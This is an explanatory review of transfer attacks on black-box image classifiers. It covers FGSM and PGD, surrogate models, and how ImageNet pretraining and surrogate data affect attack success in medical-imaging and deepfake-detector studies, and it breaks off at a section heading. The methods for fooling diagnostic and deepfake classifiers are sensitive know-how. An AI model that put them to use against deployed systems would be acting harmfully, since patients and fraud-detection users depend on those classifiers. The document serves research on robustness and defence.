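# How pretraining and the choice of surrogate dataset affect transfer attacks on black-box classifiers

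## How a transfer attack works and what a surrogate is made from

An image classifier assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels, such as "panda" or "diseased retina". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by running labelled images through it and adjusting the weights until its outputs fit the labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot see inside the classifier under attack, called the target, so they craft adversarial examples on their own model, called the surrogate, and submit them to the target. Before crafting any examples, the attacker chooses whether to start the surrogate from weights that somebody else has already trained and published, and what data to train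 it on.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would switch a network's answer, and for every network they studied, they found changes that a person could hardly see. The altered images also fooled other networks, including some with a different number of layers and some trained on a separate half of the data. In one test on handwritten digits, a set of altered images fooled one small network every time and a second, smaller network 20.3% of the time. Random noise of a larger average size never fooled the second network. The changes therefore exploit something the two networks have in common, and a transfer attack depends on the networks having enough in common.

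### What the attacker can see

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture (the layout of its layers), training data and training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send inputs and read the answers. A range of gray-box attacks falls between the two, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Many transfer experiments would count as gray-box because the experimenter gives the surrogate the target's architecture or training data. Researchers usually still call them black-box if the attacker has no access to the target's weights and gradients, so readers need to check what else the attacker knew in each study.

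Gradients make adversarial examples easy to craft. For a given image, the gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the network's error. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient in one backward pass, but an attacker without them needs another method.

An attacker without access to the target's gradient can query the target many times. NIST describes score-based attacks, which use the target's confidence scores to estimate the gradient, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can instead take the gradient from a surrogate and send the target only the finished images. Hybrid attacks train the surrogate on the target's answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) took this approach and reported success rates of 96.19% and 88.94%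 against models hosted by Amazon and Google after 800 queries.

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, can do and knows. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020), the attacker wants any wrong answer, can alter only the images that go into the finished system, must keep the changes subtle, and cannot query the target. The attacker never has the target's weights. Depending on the experiment, the attacker may also lack the target's architecture or training data, or not know whether it started from pretrained weights.

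### Two ways to craft an adversarial example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. $\theta$ is the weights of the model used to craft the example, which in a transfer attack is the surrogate. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, $+1$ or $-1$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient up or down by exactly that amount. The attacker then clips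 any value outside the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an ordinary 8-bit image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

Such small changes can do so much damage because their effects add up across the image. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. If the image has $n$ values and the weights have an average size of $m$, changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.01$ the total shifts by about 10.5, although each value contributes only 0.00007 on average. When they tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

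The size of a budget depends on the scale of the pixel values. That 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps between black and white. Bortsova and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.02$ on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about two and a half steps. They chose it as the largest budget at which the changes still looked subtle on all three kinds of medical image they studied.

FGSM as written is untargeted: any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label $t$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions. For the targeted one the attacker puts $t$ in place of $y$ and a minus sign in place of the plus, so that the step lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants:

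$$x_{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, and that gradient may point the wrong way once the image has moved. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test of robustness, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

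$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

In this formula, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any image with a change outside $S$ to the nearest allowed image. If the limit applies to each pixel, the projection clips each pixel value to its allowed range. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale reaches 108 after four upward steps. A fifth step would make it 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

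Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points within the budget and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But their evidence concerns the model whose gradients the attacker has, which in a transfer attack is the surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared FGSM with a ten-step version that starts from the original image instead of a random point. Both attacks used a budget of 16/255 on a 0 to 1 scale and a ResNet-50 surrogate. Against the surrogate itself, FGSM succeeded 49.2% of the time and the ten-step version 99.6%. Against a different network, VGG-16, FGSM did better, succeeding 54.6% of the time compared with 36.5% for the ten-step version. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the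 ten-step attack exploits quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share. FGSM does not always transfer better, however. Bortsova and colleagues found it stronger than PGD on retinal photographs but saw little difference on chest X-rays and tissue slides.

### Where the surrogate's weights come from

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) lists the surrogate model and the surrogate dataset, along with the crafting algorithm, as components that affect whether an attack transfers. The attacker picks an architecture for the model and then needs weights for it.

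With random initialisation, the surrogate starts from random weights and learns everything from the attacker's own data. With pretraining, the attacker downloads a checkpoint, the published weights of a model already trained on a large dataset. For images, that dataset is very often ImageNet, a big public collection of labelled photographs. The network has a backbone, which turns an image into features (numerical summaries of shapes, textures and the like), and final classification layers, which turn the features into a label. The checkpoint's labels rarely suit the new task, so the attacker replaces the final layers and trains further. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while last-layer tuning adjusts only the new final layers and leaves the backbone unchanged. With last-layer tuning, the gradient used to craft adversarial examples therefore passes back through backbone weights that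 anyone can download.

Mao and colleagues reason that commercial services train on far more data than an attacker could process, but that a public checkpoint lets the attacker benefit from a large training run without paying for one. All their pretrained surrogates classified images much more accurately than the same networks without pretraining. However, a more accurate surrogate is not necessarily a better one to attack from.

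Owners of classifiers also save money by using pretrained models. NIST notes that organisations increasingly rely on these models, either directly or after fine-tuning, so a surrogate and its target may come from the same checkpoint. They have shared pretraining if both were pretrained on the same source data, even if they come from different checkpoints. For example, two networks with different architectures can both have been pretrained on ImageNet, but they cannot have started from the same weights, because a checkpoint fits only the architecture it came from.

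### Three sets of data

"The attacker used ImageNet" can mean that the attacker started from a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet, trained or fine-tuned the surrogate on it, or perturbed its images and sent them to the target. The table separates these three uses of data for the pretrained surrogates in two tasks from Mao and colleagues (recognising objects and classifying faces by gender) and in the retinal disease task from Bortsova and colleagues.

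| Task | Data behind the checkpoint | Surrogate dataset | Images perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | All of ImageNet | Ten ImageNet classes, about 500 images each | 200 ImageNet images, 20 per class |
| Gender | All of ImageNet | 10,000 face photographs | 200 face photographs |
| Retinal disease | ImageNet | 39,030 retinal photographs | Test images from a separate set of 10,644 |

In the object task, all three datasets come from ImageNet, and the surrogate dataset is part of the data used to pretrain the checkpoint. A surrogate without pretraining therefore differs from a pretrained one both in its starting weights and in how much of ImageNet it has learned from. In the retinal task, the datasets are separate. Bortsova and colleagues also split their retinal photographs for training and validation into two halves with no patients in common, so they could train the target and surrogate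 on the same half or on different halves.

Data match and data mismatch refer only to how the surrogate dataset compares with the data the owner used to train the target for its task. A surrogate can share the target's pretraining data and still have a data mismatch, or have a data match despite different pretraining data.

### Two measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. Studies differ on whether to include images that the target already misclassified before the attack. Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 images. The target misclassifies 10 of the originals and 46 of the perturbed versions, including those same 10. The success rate is 46% if every image is counted, and 40% (36 out of 90) if only the images that the target first classified correctly are counted. The formula in Wang and colleagues counts every image, so an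 attacker who changed nothing would score 10% in this example.

Medical studies tend to report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead. The curve plots the share of diseased patients whom the classifier flags against the share of healthy patients whom it flags by mistake, as the flagging threshold varies. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient's image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy patient's image.

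For example, a classifier might score two diseased images 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy ones 0.4 and 0.2. The diseased image scores higher in all four diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 1. After an attack, the diseased images score 0.45 and 0.3, and the healthy ones 0.7 and 0.4. The diseased image now scores higher in only one pair (0.45 against 0.4), so the AUC falls to 0.25.

A classifier that scored images at random would have an AUC of about 0.5. A lower AUC is worse than chance, and a clinic that examined the highest-scoring patients first would tend to see healthy patients before sick ones. An untargeted attack produces this result because the attacker uses each image's correct label to push diseased scores down and healthy scores up. At an AUC of 0, every diseased image ranks below every healthy one. The classifier's owner could correct the ranking by reversing the scores, but only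 if they knew that all the images had been tampered with.

The two measures can disagree. If an attack had lowered all four original scores to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a clinic that flags scores above 0.5 would have missed both diseased patients. The ranking would not have changed, so the AUC would still have been 1. Readers therefore cannot convert figures in one measure into the other.

A fall in AUC could also come from ordinary damage to the image. To check, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the same perturbations across the pixels, which keeps their size but destroys their pattern. On retinal photographs, with randomly initialised networks and $\epsilon = 0.02$, transferred PGD examples lowered the target's average AUC from 0.86 to 0.56, while the shuffled versions lowered it only to 0.85.

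## The argument that pretraining makes attacks cheap, and two views that limit it

An attacker who cannot see the target has to guess what the surrogate should have in common with it. Public checkpoints make the guess easier, because the owners of classifiers use them too. Some researchers therefore argue that pretraining makes attacks cheap. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many owners build their classifiers from public checkpoints, or train them on data much like the data behind those checkpoints.
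2. Fine-tuning keeps much of what the checkpoint learned, including its weaknesses.
3. An attacker can download the same checkpoint, or a similar one, at almost no cost.
4. Perturbations crafted on the checkpoint, or on a surrogate fine-tuned from it, therefore carry over to the classifiers that owners built from it.

Few people dispute that checkpoints are easy to get. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes that attackers can download encoders (another name for backbones) from open platforms, even if they do not know what task the owner will use them for. It is harder to know which checkpoint to download. In *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), the attacker knows exactly which pretrained model the target came from but has no access to the fine-tuning. In *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023), the attacker knows only that the owner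 used a model pretrained on a common large dataset, so the surrogate may have a different checkpoint and even a different architecture. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), the attacker avoids this problem by publishing a pretrained model, waiting for others to fine-tune it, and then attacking the fine-tuned models.

Much less is known about how many owners use public checkpoints. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) calls public backbones the most common choice for researchers and engineers, but does not count how many deployed classifiers use one. Bortsova and colleagues cite a survey of medical image analysis in which pretraining on ImageNet was common. Neither source gives a figure for commercial services.

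The conclusion also doesn't strictly follow from the premises, because fine-tuning could keep most of a checkpoint's useful features and still change the particular responses that a perturbation exploits. Supporters of the argument therefore need a reason to expect the weaknesses to survive fine-tuning, and they have offered two.

### Accurate surrogates and inherited weaknesses

Mao and colleagues start from the idea that a surrogate should resemble its target. A commercial classifier makes few errors, so an accurate surrogate should be more like it than an inaccurate one. They describe pretraining as a way to get "a decent model with few efforts". They also argue that the two models should be more alike when the surrogate dataset is closer to the target's training data. An attacker with few images can add rotated, flipped or recoloured copies, or add adversarial versions of the images so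 that the surrogate relies on features that small changes cannot reverse. They also point out that a transfer attack needs no information from the target, which makes it cheaper and harder to notice than an attack that sends many queries.

This reasoning would apply equally to a target trained from scratch, provided that accurate models resemble one another. But Mao and colleagues came to doubt that they do. In one of their tasks, pretraining made the surrogates more accurate and helped targeted attacks but hurt untargeted ones. If the surrogates had come to resemble the target more closely, both kinds of attack should have improved. They conclude that similarity between models is very hard to define and that researchers should not define it by comparing accuracy.

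Arakelyan and colleagues instead exploit weaknesses that a classifier may inherit from a published backbone. They study backbones that learned from unlabelled images, for example by predicting the colours of a black-and-white photograph. This pretraining takes so much data and computing power that owners use a published backbone rather than train their own. The attacker can then work directly on that backbone, without a classifier, labels or knowledge of the owner's task. The attack changes an image until the backbone's features for it are as different as possible from those of the original.

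Last-layer tuning shows most clearly why this might work, because the target keeps an exact copy of the public backbone. The attacker can therefore compute the target's features for any image. The attacker does not know the final layers, but those layers receive only the features. If an altered picture of a panda no longer produces panda-like features, the final layers have little information from which to predict "panda". After full fine-tuning, the target's backbone is no longer identical to the public one, so the attack depends on it not having changed too much.

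Arakelyan and colleagues stress how few resources such an attack needs. They estimate that black-box attacks that query the target need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. NIST puts the number below 1,000 for recent methods, so a transfer attack may save fewer queries than Arakelyan and colleagues suggest. Even so, a classifier's owner can limit how many queries each user sends, but this doesn't stop an attacker who submits only finished images.

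### The compatibility view

Bortsova and colleagues also expect pretraining to help, but only when it makes the surrogate and the target alike. Their reasoning is based on decision boundaries, the sets of inputs at which a classifier switches from one label to another. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed enough to cross a boundary. Suppose an attacker changes an image step by step in one direction. The surrogate switches label after 5 steps and the target after 6, so a change of 7 steps fools both. If another target switches only after 12 steps, the same change fools only the surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the boundaries of different networks are, on average, closer to each other than to the images, as with the surrogate and the first target.

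Pretraining could make networks' decision boundaries more similar in two ways. First, networks with the same architecture can start from the same weights, and they may stay close to each other because pretrained networks learn a new task quickly. Second, pretrained networks may keep some of the features they learned from ImageNet, which could make even networks with different architectures alike. Bortsova and colleagues think identical starting weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since pretraining also increased transfer between different architectures. They add that a network that gains a lot of accuracy from pretraining has probably kept a lot of what it learned from ImageNet. Where pretraining barely improves accuracy, it should also increase transfer only slightly.

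If they are right, pretraining alone does not make a surrogate better. A pretrained surrogate should do better than a randomly initialised one against a target that also started from ImageNet weights, but it could do worse against a target that started from random weights. How easy attacks are in practice would then depend heavily on how many owners use public checkpoints, the premise with the least evidence. Bortsova and colleagues also warn against assuming that an attack that works between pretrained networks will work as well between randomly initialised ones.

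The choice of attack algorithm may matter too. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a paper on classifiers that separate manipulated pictures of faces from authentic ones, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) argue that transfer depends on the surrogate, the attack and the target together. Two networks with the same architecture may respond alike to small changes in an image even if they learned from different data, and networks with different architectures may pick up the same features if they learned from the same data. One attack may exploit the first kind of similarity and another the second, so a surrogate that suits a target under one attack may suit it less well under another.

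This explanation is partly conjecture. Mamede and colleagues measured success rates without directly comparing the networks' gradients or features, and they trained each detector only once, so they cannot tell how much chance in training affected their results. Because shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer, they infer, in agreement with the first group of researchers, that fine-tuning does not erase the sensitivities a network gets from its checkpoint.

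On this view, a failed attack may show only that the attacker picked an unsuitable surrogate, and someone with many different surrogates might succeed with another. Pretrained checkpoints make such a collection easier to build, which supports part of the argument that pretraining makes attacks easier. But the attacker still has to find out which surrogate works, and the most reliable way is to try the examples on the target.

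Similarity between models can't explain why attacks transfer if transfer is the only evidence of similarity. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, also point out a problem with treating similarity as one overall property. Earlier studies found that swapping the surrogate and the target changes the success rate, even though similarity is symmetric. Targeted and untargeted attacks also transfer at different rates, although two models with nearly the same decision boundaries should usually agree on the wrong label too. Mamede and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by comparing models on architecture, pretraining and training data, which an experimenter can set, and by counting each direction of attack separately.

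### The sceptical view

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues doubt that real attackers would do as well as researchers do in the laboratory. Researchers typically take several models trained on the same benchmark dataset, such as ImageNet, craft adversarial examples on one and try them on the others. The models differ in architecture but share training images and labels. A real attacker may have no access to the target's data, so they think this practice has probably produced "overly optimistic estimates" of transfer.

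Bortsova and colleagues write that, as far as they know, every earlier study of black-box attacks on medical image classifiers trained the surrogate and target on the same data. Mao and colleagues make a similar complaint about laboratory studies in general. They add that an attacker does not know a commercial service's architecture or training settings, and that the service returns several labels at once, from a much longer list than the surrogate uses.

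Shared benchmarks also make it hard to separate the effect of a common pretrained checkpoint from the effect of common data. When one ImageNet classifier is used to attack another, both have learned the same labels from the same images. A test in which both models start from ImageNet is still realistic when the owner fine-tunes an ImageNet checkpoint and the attacker downloads one. It becomes too generous to the attacker if it also provides the owner's own images, such as a hospital's private scans.

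Inkawhich and colleagues designed a targeted attack for models with no labels in common and found that it could work, so they don't conclude that transfer attacks fail without shared data either. The attacker first sends the target a few ordinary images to learn which of its labels correspond to the surrogate's.

Katzir and Elovici object instead that an attacker cannot tell from a high average success rate whether a particular example will fool a particular target. An altered image that fools the surrogate also fools the target only if one of the target's boundaries separates it from the original. The attacker therefore needs to know where the target's boundary lies near that image, and cannot work this out from the general resemblance between the models.

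Katzir and Elovici attribute the position of the decision boundary to the training data, the learning algorithm and luck. Luck matters because a network usually starts from random weights. Training moves the boundary to fit the images where they are plentiful, but where they are scarce the boundary stays roughly where the random weights put it. An attacker might learn what data and algorithm the owner used, but cannot control the owner's random starting weights.

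This matters most to attackers who cannot risk failure. Katzir and Elovici give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system unnoticed. They think such a person would reject an attack with an 80% chance of success because it leaves a 20% chance of detection. They say the same of state-sponsored spies, who may spend years on an operation and want to protect their identity and methods. From this they conclude that transfer attacks pose far less danger to real systems than researchers commonly believe.

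That conclusion is too broad, because many attackers can tolerate failed attempts. Katzir and Elovici put typical success rates in earlier studies at around 30–70%. A fraudster who submits 100 altered images at a success rate of 30% can expect about 30 to get through, and may not care which ones. The argument from luck is also weaker for pretrained targets. All the neural networks in Katzir and Elovici's experiments started from random weights. If an owner fine-tunes a public checkpoint, the backbone's starting weights are public, and only the new final layers start from random values. Pretraining may therefore remove some of the uncertainty their argument relies on, although their experiments did not test this.

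### Where the views part

Five questions divide these researchers:

1. **Does pretraining add more than matching data?** On the original argument, a public checkpoint can make up for not having the owner's data. On the compatibility view, shared pretraining and shared data are both ways of making two models alike, and either could matter more in a given case. Comparing them requires experiments that change one while holding the other fixed.

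2. **Why does pretraining help?** If identical starting weights are the cause, the attacker needs the exact checkpoint that the owner used. If retained ImageNet features are the cause, another ImageNet checkpoint might do, even one with a different architecture. If the benefit came from accuracy alone, as in the reasoning that Mao and colleagues set out and then questioned, a pretrained surrogate would also help against targets trained from scratch.

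3. **Does the advantage survive full fine-tuning?** Mamede and colleagues think that inherited sensitivities persist through fine-tuning. Arakelyan and colleagues report that attacks from fine-tuned surrogates become much weaker when the owner has adjusted all the target's weights, but that attacks on the bare backbone remain effective.

4. **How alike must the data be?** Inkawhich and colleagues consider a shared dataset unrealistic, yet their own attack does without one. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) goes further and reports successful attacks by someone who knows neither the pretraining data nor the owner's data. That attacker does have the target's encoder, however, so a shared checkpoint may be making up for the missing data.

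5. **Does any of this hold for deployed services?** An attacker usually cannot find out whether a commercial classifier started from a public checkpoint. A success rate from the laboratory is useful to that attacker only if the service resembles the laboratory's targets, and if the attacker can tolerate the failures that the average conceals.

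## Shared pretraining against shared training data: controlled comparisons

Two studies varied pretraining and training data separately. Bortsova and colleagues compared medical image classifiers that started from ImageNet weights with others that started from random weights. In the final version of their study, published in 2021, they write that they knew of no earlier comparison of this kind. Mamede and colleagues compared deepfake detectors, half pretrained on ImageNet and half on photographs of faces.

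### Starting weights in three medical tasks

Bortsova and colleagues trained classifiers to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, label 14 conditions in chest X-rays, or detect the spread of cancer in small patches from lymph node slides. For each task, they trained four Inception-v3 and four DenseNet-121 networks, starting two of each from ImageNet weights and two from random weights. They could therefore attack every target using a surrogate with either architecture and either type of starting weights. All the networks for a task learned from the same half of its training images, so surrogate and target always had the same training data.

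Pretrained networks with the same architecture started from the same checkpoint, while those with different architectures shared only their pretraining data, ImageNet. The randomly initialised networks all started from different weights.

The attacks were FGSM and a 20-step PGD, with $\epsilon = 0.02$ on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both architectures. In the attack rows, the first figure is for a surrogate with the target's architecture and the second is for a surrogate with the other architecture. A lower AUC means a stronger attack.

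| Target's start | Surrogate's start | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.69 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |

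The effect was largest on retinal photographs. When target and surrogate had the same architecture and both were pretrained, the target's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00, an almost complete reversal of its ranking. When neither was pretrained, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44. When only the target was pretrained, it fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

The remaining combination, a pretrained surrogate against a randomly initialised target, tests whether pretraining makes a better surrogate in general. Here it did not, as the pretrained surrogate lowered the target's AUC only to 0.63, while a randomly initialised surrogate lowered it to 0.44. Pretrained networks were clearly better at the task itself, with an AUC of 0.94 compared with 0.86 for randomly initialised ones, so an attacker who chose the more accurate surrogate would have had the weaker attack.

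Chest X-rays gave the same pattern with smaller differences. However, when the architectures differed, attacks from a randomly initialised surrogate lowered a pretrained target to 0.59 and a randomly initialised target only to 0.64, even though the pretrained target had started higher. Some of the weakness of pretrained X-ray classifiers therefore seems unrelated to how the surrogate was initialised.

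On tissue slides the result was reversed. With the same architecture, attacks between two pretrained networks lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.61, while attacks between two randomly initialised networks lowered it to 0.41. Bortsova and colleagues also report results for eight combinations of architecture and attack. On tissue slides, transfer was lower between pretrained networks in seven of them and equal to two decimal places in the eighth. On the other two kinds of image, it was higher between pretrained networks in all eight.

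This reversal matters more to the owner of a classifier than to an attacker, because it compares two different targets and an attacker can choose only the surrogate. On tissue slides, the better surrogate was still the one initialised the same way as the target. Against a pretrained target with the same architecture, a pretrained surrogate lowered the AUC to 0.61 and a randomly initialised one lowered it to 0.71. Against a randomly initialised target, the pretrained surrogate lowered the AUC to 0.60 and the randomly initialised one lowered it to 0.41.

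Nearly all of that advantage, however, came from DenseNet-121. Against a pretrained Inception-v3 target, a pretrained Inception-v3 surrogate lowered the target's AUC to 0.67 with FGSM and 0.72 with PGD, while a randomly initialised one lowered it to 0.67 and 0.71. When the surrogate and target had different architectures, the advantage disappeared.

Bortsova and colleagues noticed that attacks transferred better between pretrained networks on tasks where pretraining improved accuracy more. On clean images, pretraining raised the AUC by 0.08 for retinal photographs, by 0.03 for chest X-rays and not at all for tissue slides. When surrogate and target shared an architecture, the AUC under attack was 0.44 lower for pretrained pairs than for randomly initialized pairs on retinal photographs, 0.17 lower on chest X-rays and 0.20 higher on tissue slides. This ordering fits their idea that networks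 that gain more from ImageNet pretraining also retain more of it. But three tasks are very few for a correlation, and they differ in image size, number of images and number of labels.

### Training images in the same three tasks

In a separate experiment, Bortsova and colleagues started every model from random weights and varied the surrogate's dataset. They trained the target on one half of the training images and three surrogates on the same half, the other half, and half of that other half. For retinal photographs, these three datasets had 39,030, 39,028 and 19,514 images, respectively.

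| Surrogate dataset | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same half as the target | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| The other half | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| A quarter, from the other half | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.71 |

As before, the first figure in each cell is for the same architecture and the second for different ones.

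The two halves came from the same collection and were equal or nearly equal in size, so the mismatch was mild. A real attacker would usually have images from other hospitals and scanners. Even so, the attack was weaker in all three tasks when the architectures were the same. It weakened most on tissue slides, where the AUC after the attack rose from 0.41 to 0.67.

On retinal photographs, using fewer images weakened the attack more than using different ones. Switching the attacker to the other half of the data raised the classifier's AUC under attack by 0.12, and then discarding half of those images raised it by another 0.19. On tissue slides, discarding half the images made almost no difference. The smaller dataset still had 73,728 images, which may have been enough.

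On retinal photographs, the rise in the target's average AUC from 0.44 to 0.56 came entirely from Inception-v3, according to the per-architecture results in Bortsova and colleagues. When the Inception-v3 surrogate was trained on the target's own images, the attack reduced the target's AUC to 0.29 with FGSM and 0.51 with PGD, compared with 0.54 and 0.74 when the surrogate was trained on the other half of the data. For DenseNet-121, the figures were 0.45 and 0.53 with the same images and 0.45 and 0.51 with the others, so training on different images did not weaken the attack. Each of these figures comes from a single pair of trained networks, and two more training runs might have given a different average.

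When the surrogate also had a different architecture, a data match hardly helped on chest X-rays (0.64 compared with 0.65) and helped only slightly on tissue slides (0.71 compared with 0.74). It still helped on retinal photographs. An attacker who guesses the architecture wrong may gain little from stealing the owner's data.

These results can be compared with those for starting weights because both experiments include the same pair of randomly initialised networks trained on the same images. When the target was randomly initialised and the surrogate had the same architecture, matching the target's type of initialisation lowered the AUC on retinal photographs by 0.19 (from 0.63 to 0.44), and matching its training images lowered the AUC by 0.12 (from 0.56 to 0.44). On chest X-rays, the reductions were 0.15 for initialisation and 0.08 for images. On tissue slides, matching the images had the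 larger effect, lowering the AUC by 0.26, compared with 0.19 for initialisation.

Against a pretrained target, giving the surrogate the same initialisation as the target increased attack transfer by 0.80 on retinal photographs, 0.24 on chest X-rays and 0.10 on tissue slides. The experiment on training data used only randomly initialised networks, so there is no equivalent figure for matching the training images. The closest comparison is a further experiment in which both pretrained and randomly initialised networks had a data mismatch.

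### Owners with few images

In that experiment, the attacker had far more data than the target's owner. Bortsova and colleagues trained the targets on a tenth of the usual number of images, or 3,906 for retinal photographs. They trained the surrogates on the other half of the data, which had about ten times as many images and no patients in common with the targets' training data. The surrogate and target were either both pretrained or both randomly initialised.

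When the surrogate and target were both pretrained and had the same architecture, the transfer attack reduced the target's AUC on retinal photographs from 0.88 to 0.13. When their architectures differed, the AUC fell to 0.45. When both networks were randomly initialised and had the same architecture, it went from 0.61 to 0.60.

The contrast is less decisive than it looks because the randomly initialised targets performed poorly even before the attack. Their AUC of 0.61 was close to the 0.5 of random guessing, so there was little correct ranking for the attack to undo. The attack could still have pushed the AUC well below 0.5, as happened in other experiments, but a network that has learned so little about eye disease probably shares few features with a surrogate that has learned much more.

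The tissue classifiers show that a low AUC before the attack cannot fully explain the small drops. Trained from random weights on 14,892 images, they reached an average AUC of 0.81, and attacks from surrogates with the same architecture lowered it only to 0.78. Against targets trained on ten times as many images, the same kind of surrogate lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.67. Classifiers trained from scratch on small datasets thus seem hard to attack by transfer even when they work fairly well.

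Pretrained tissue classifiers fell a little further, from 0.79 to 0.73. Pretraining therefore slightly increased transfer on tissue slides when there was little data, the opposite of the result with larger training sets. On chest X-rays, pretrained networks fell from 0.69 to 0.58, and those without pretraining fell from 0.64 to 0.63.

For retinal photographs, these results support the claim that a public checkpoint can make up for not having the owner's images, since a pretrained surrogate that was not trained on them still almost reversed the target's ranking. The support is much weaker for chest X-rays. The AUC fell only to 0.58 in this experiment, compared with 0.31 when the pretrained target and surrogate shared all their training images, although the target's smaller training set may account for some of the difference. Bortsova and colleagues also did not test randomly initialised surrogates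 against these small pretrained targets, so the experiment does not show how much of the attack's effect depended on shared pretraining.

Owners with few images often need pretraining to get an acceptable classifier, so keeping their data private protects them less than it would protect an owner who could train from scratch.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues had many more networks to compare. They trained one deepfake detector for every combination of:

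- six architectures: the transformers Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S, and the convolutional networks EfficientNet-B4, ResNet34 and Xception;
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on a face recognition task;
- five sets of fake images: swapped faces, faces made to copy someone else's expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, and all of these together.

This makes 60 detectors. Each can act as the surrogate against each of the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack. Mamede and colleagues call the six architectures "backbones", meaning the layout of the network, not its weights.

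Every detector was fully fine-tuned for 51 passes through the data, so any advantage from shared pretraining persisted after all the weights had been updated.

Every detector in the study by Mamede and colleagues was pretrained on either ImageNet or faces. "Shared pretraining" here means that the surrogate and target were both pretrained on ImageNet or both on faces, rather than one on each. Because no detector was randomly initialised, the study can show only whether it helps to pretrain the surrogate on the same data as the target, not whether it helps to pretrain the surrogate at all, which is what Bortsova and colleagues asked.

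The mismatch in training data is also partial, because all 60 detectors learned from the same authentic images and only the fakes differed. Their developers also chose the best version of each detector using the same validation images. Attacks might transfer less well between detectors with no training images in common.

For each surrogate and each attack, Mamede and colleagues perturbed the same 2,000 fake images to make them pass as authentic. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on a 0 to 1 scale, about three times that of the medical study. They calculated the success rate using only fakes that the target had recognised before the attack.

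### AutoAttack and CW-EOT

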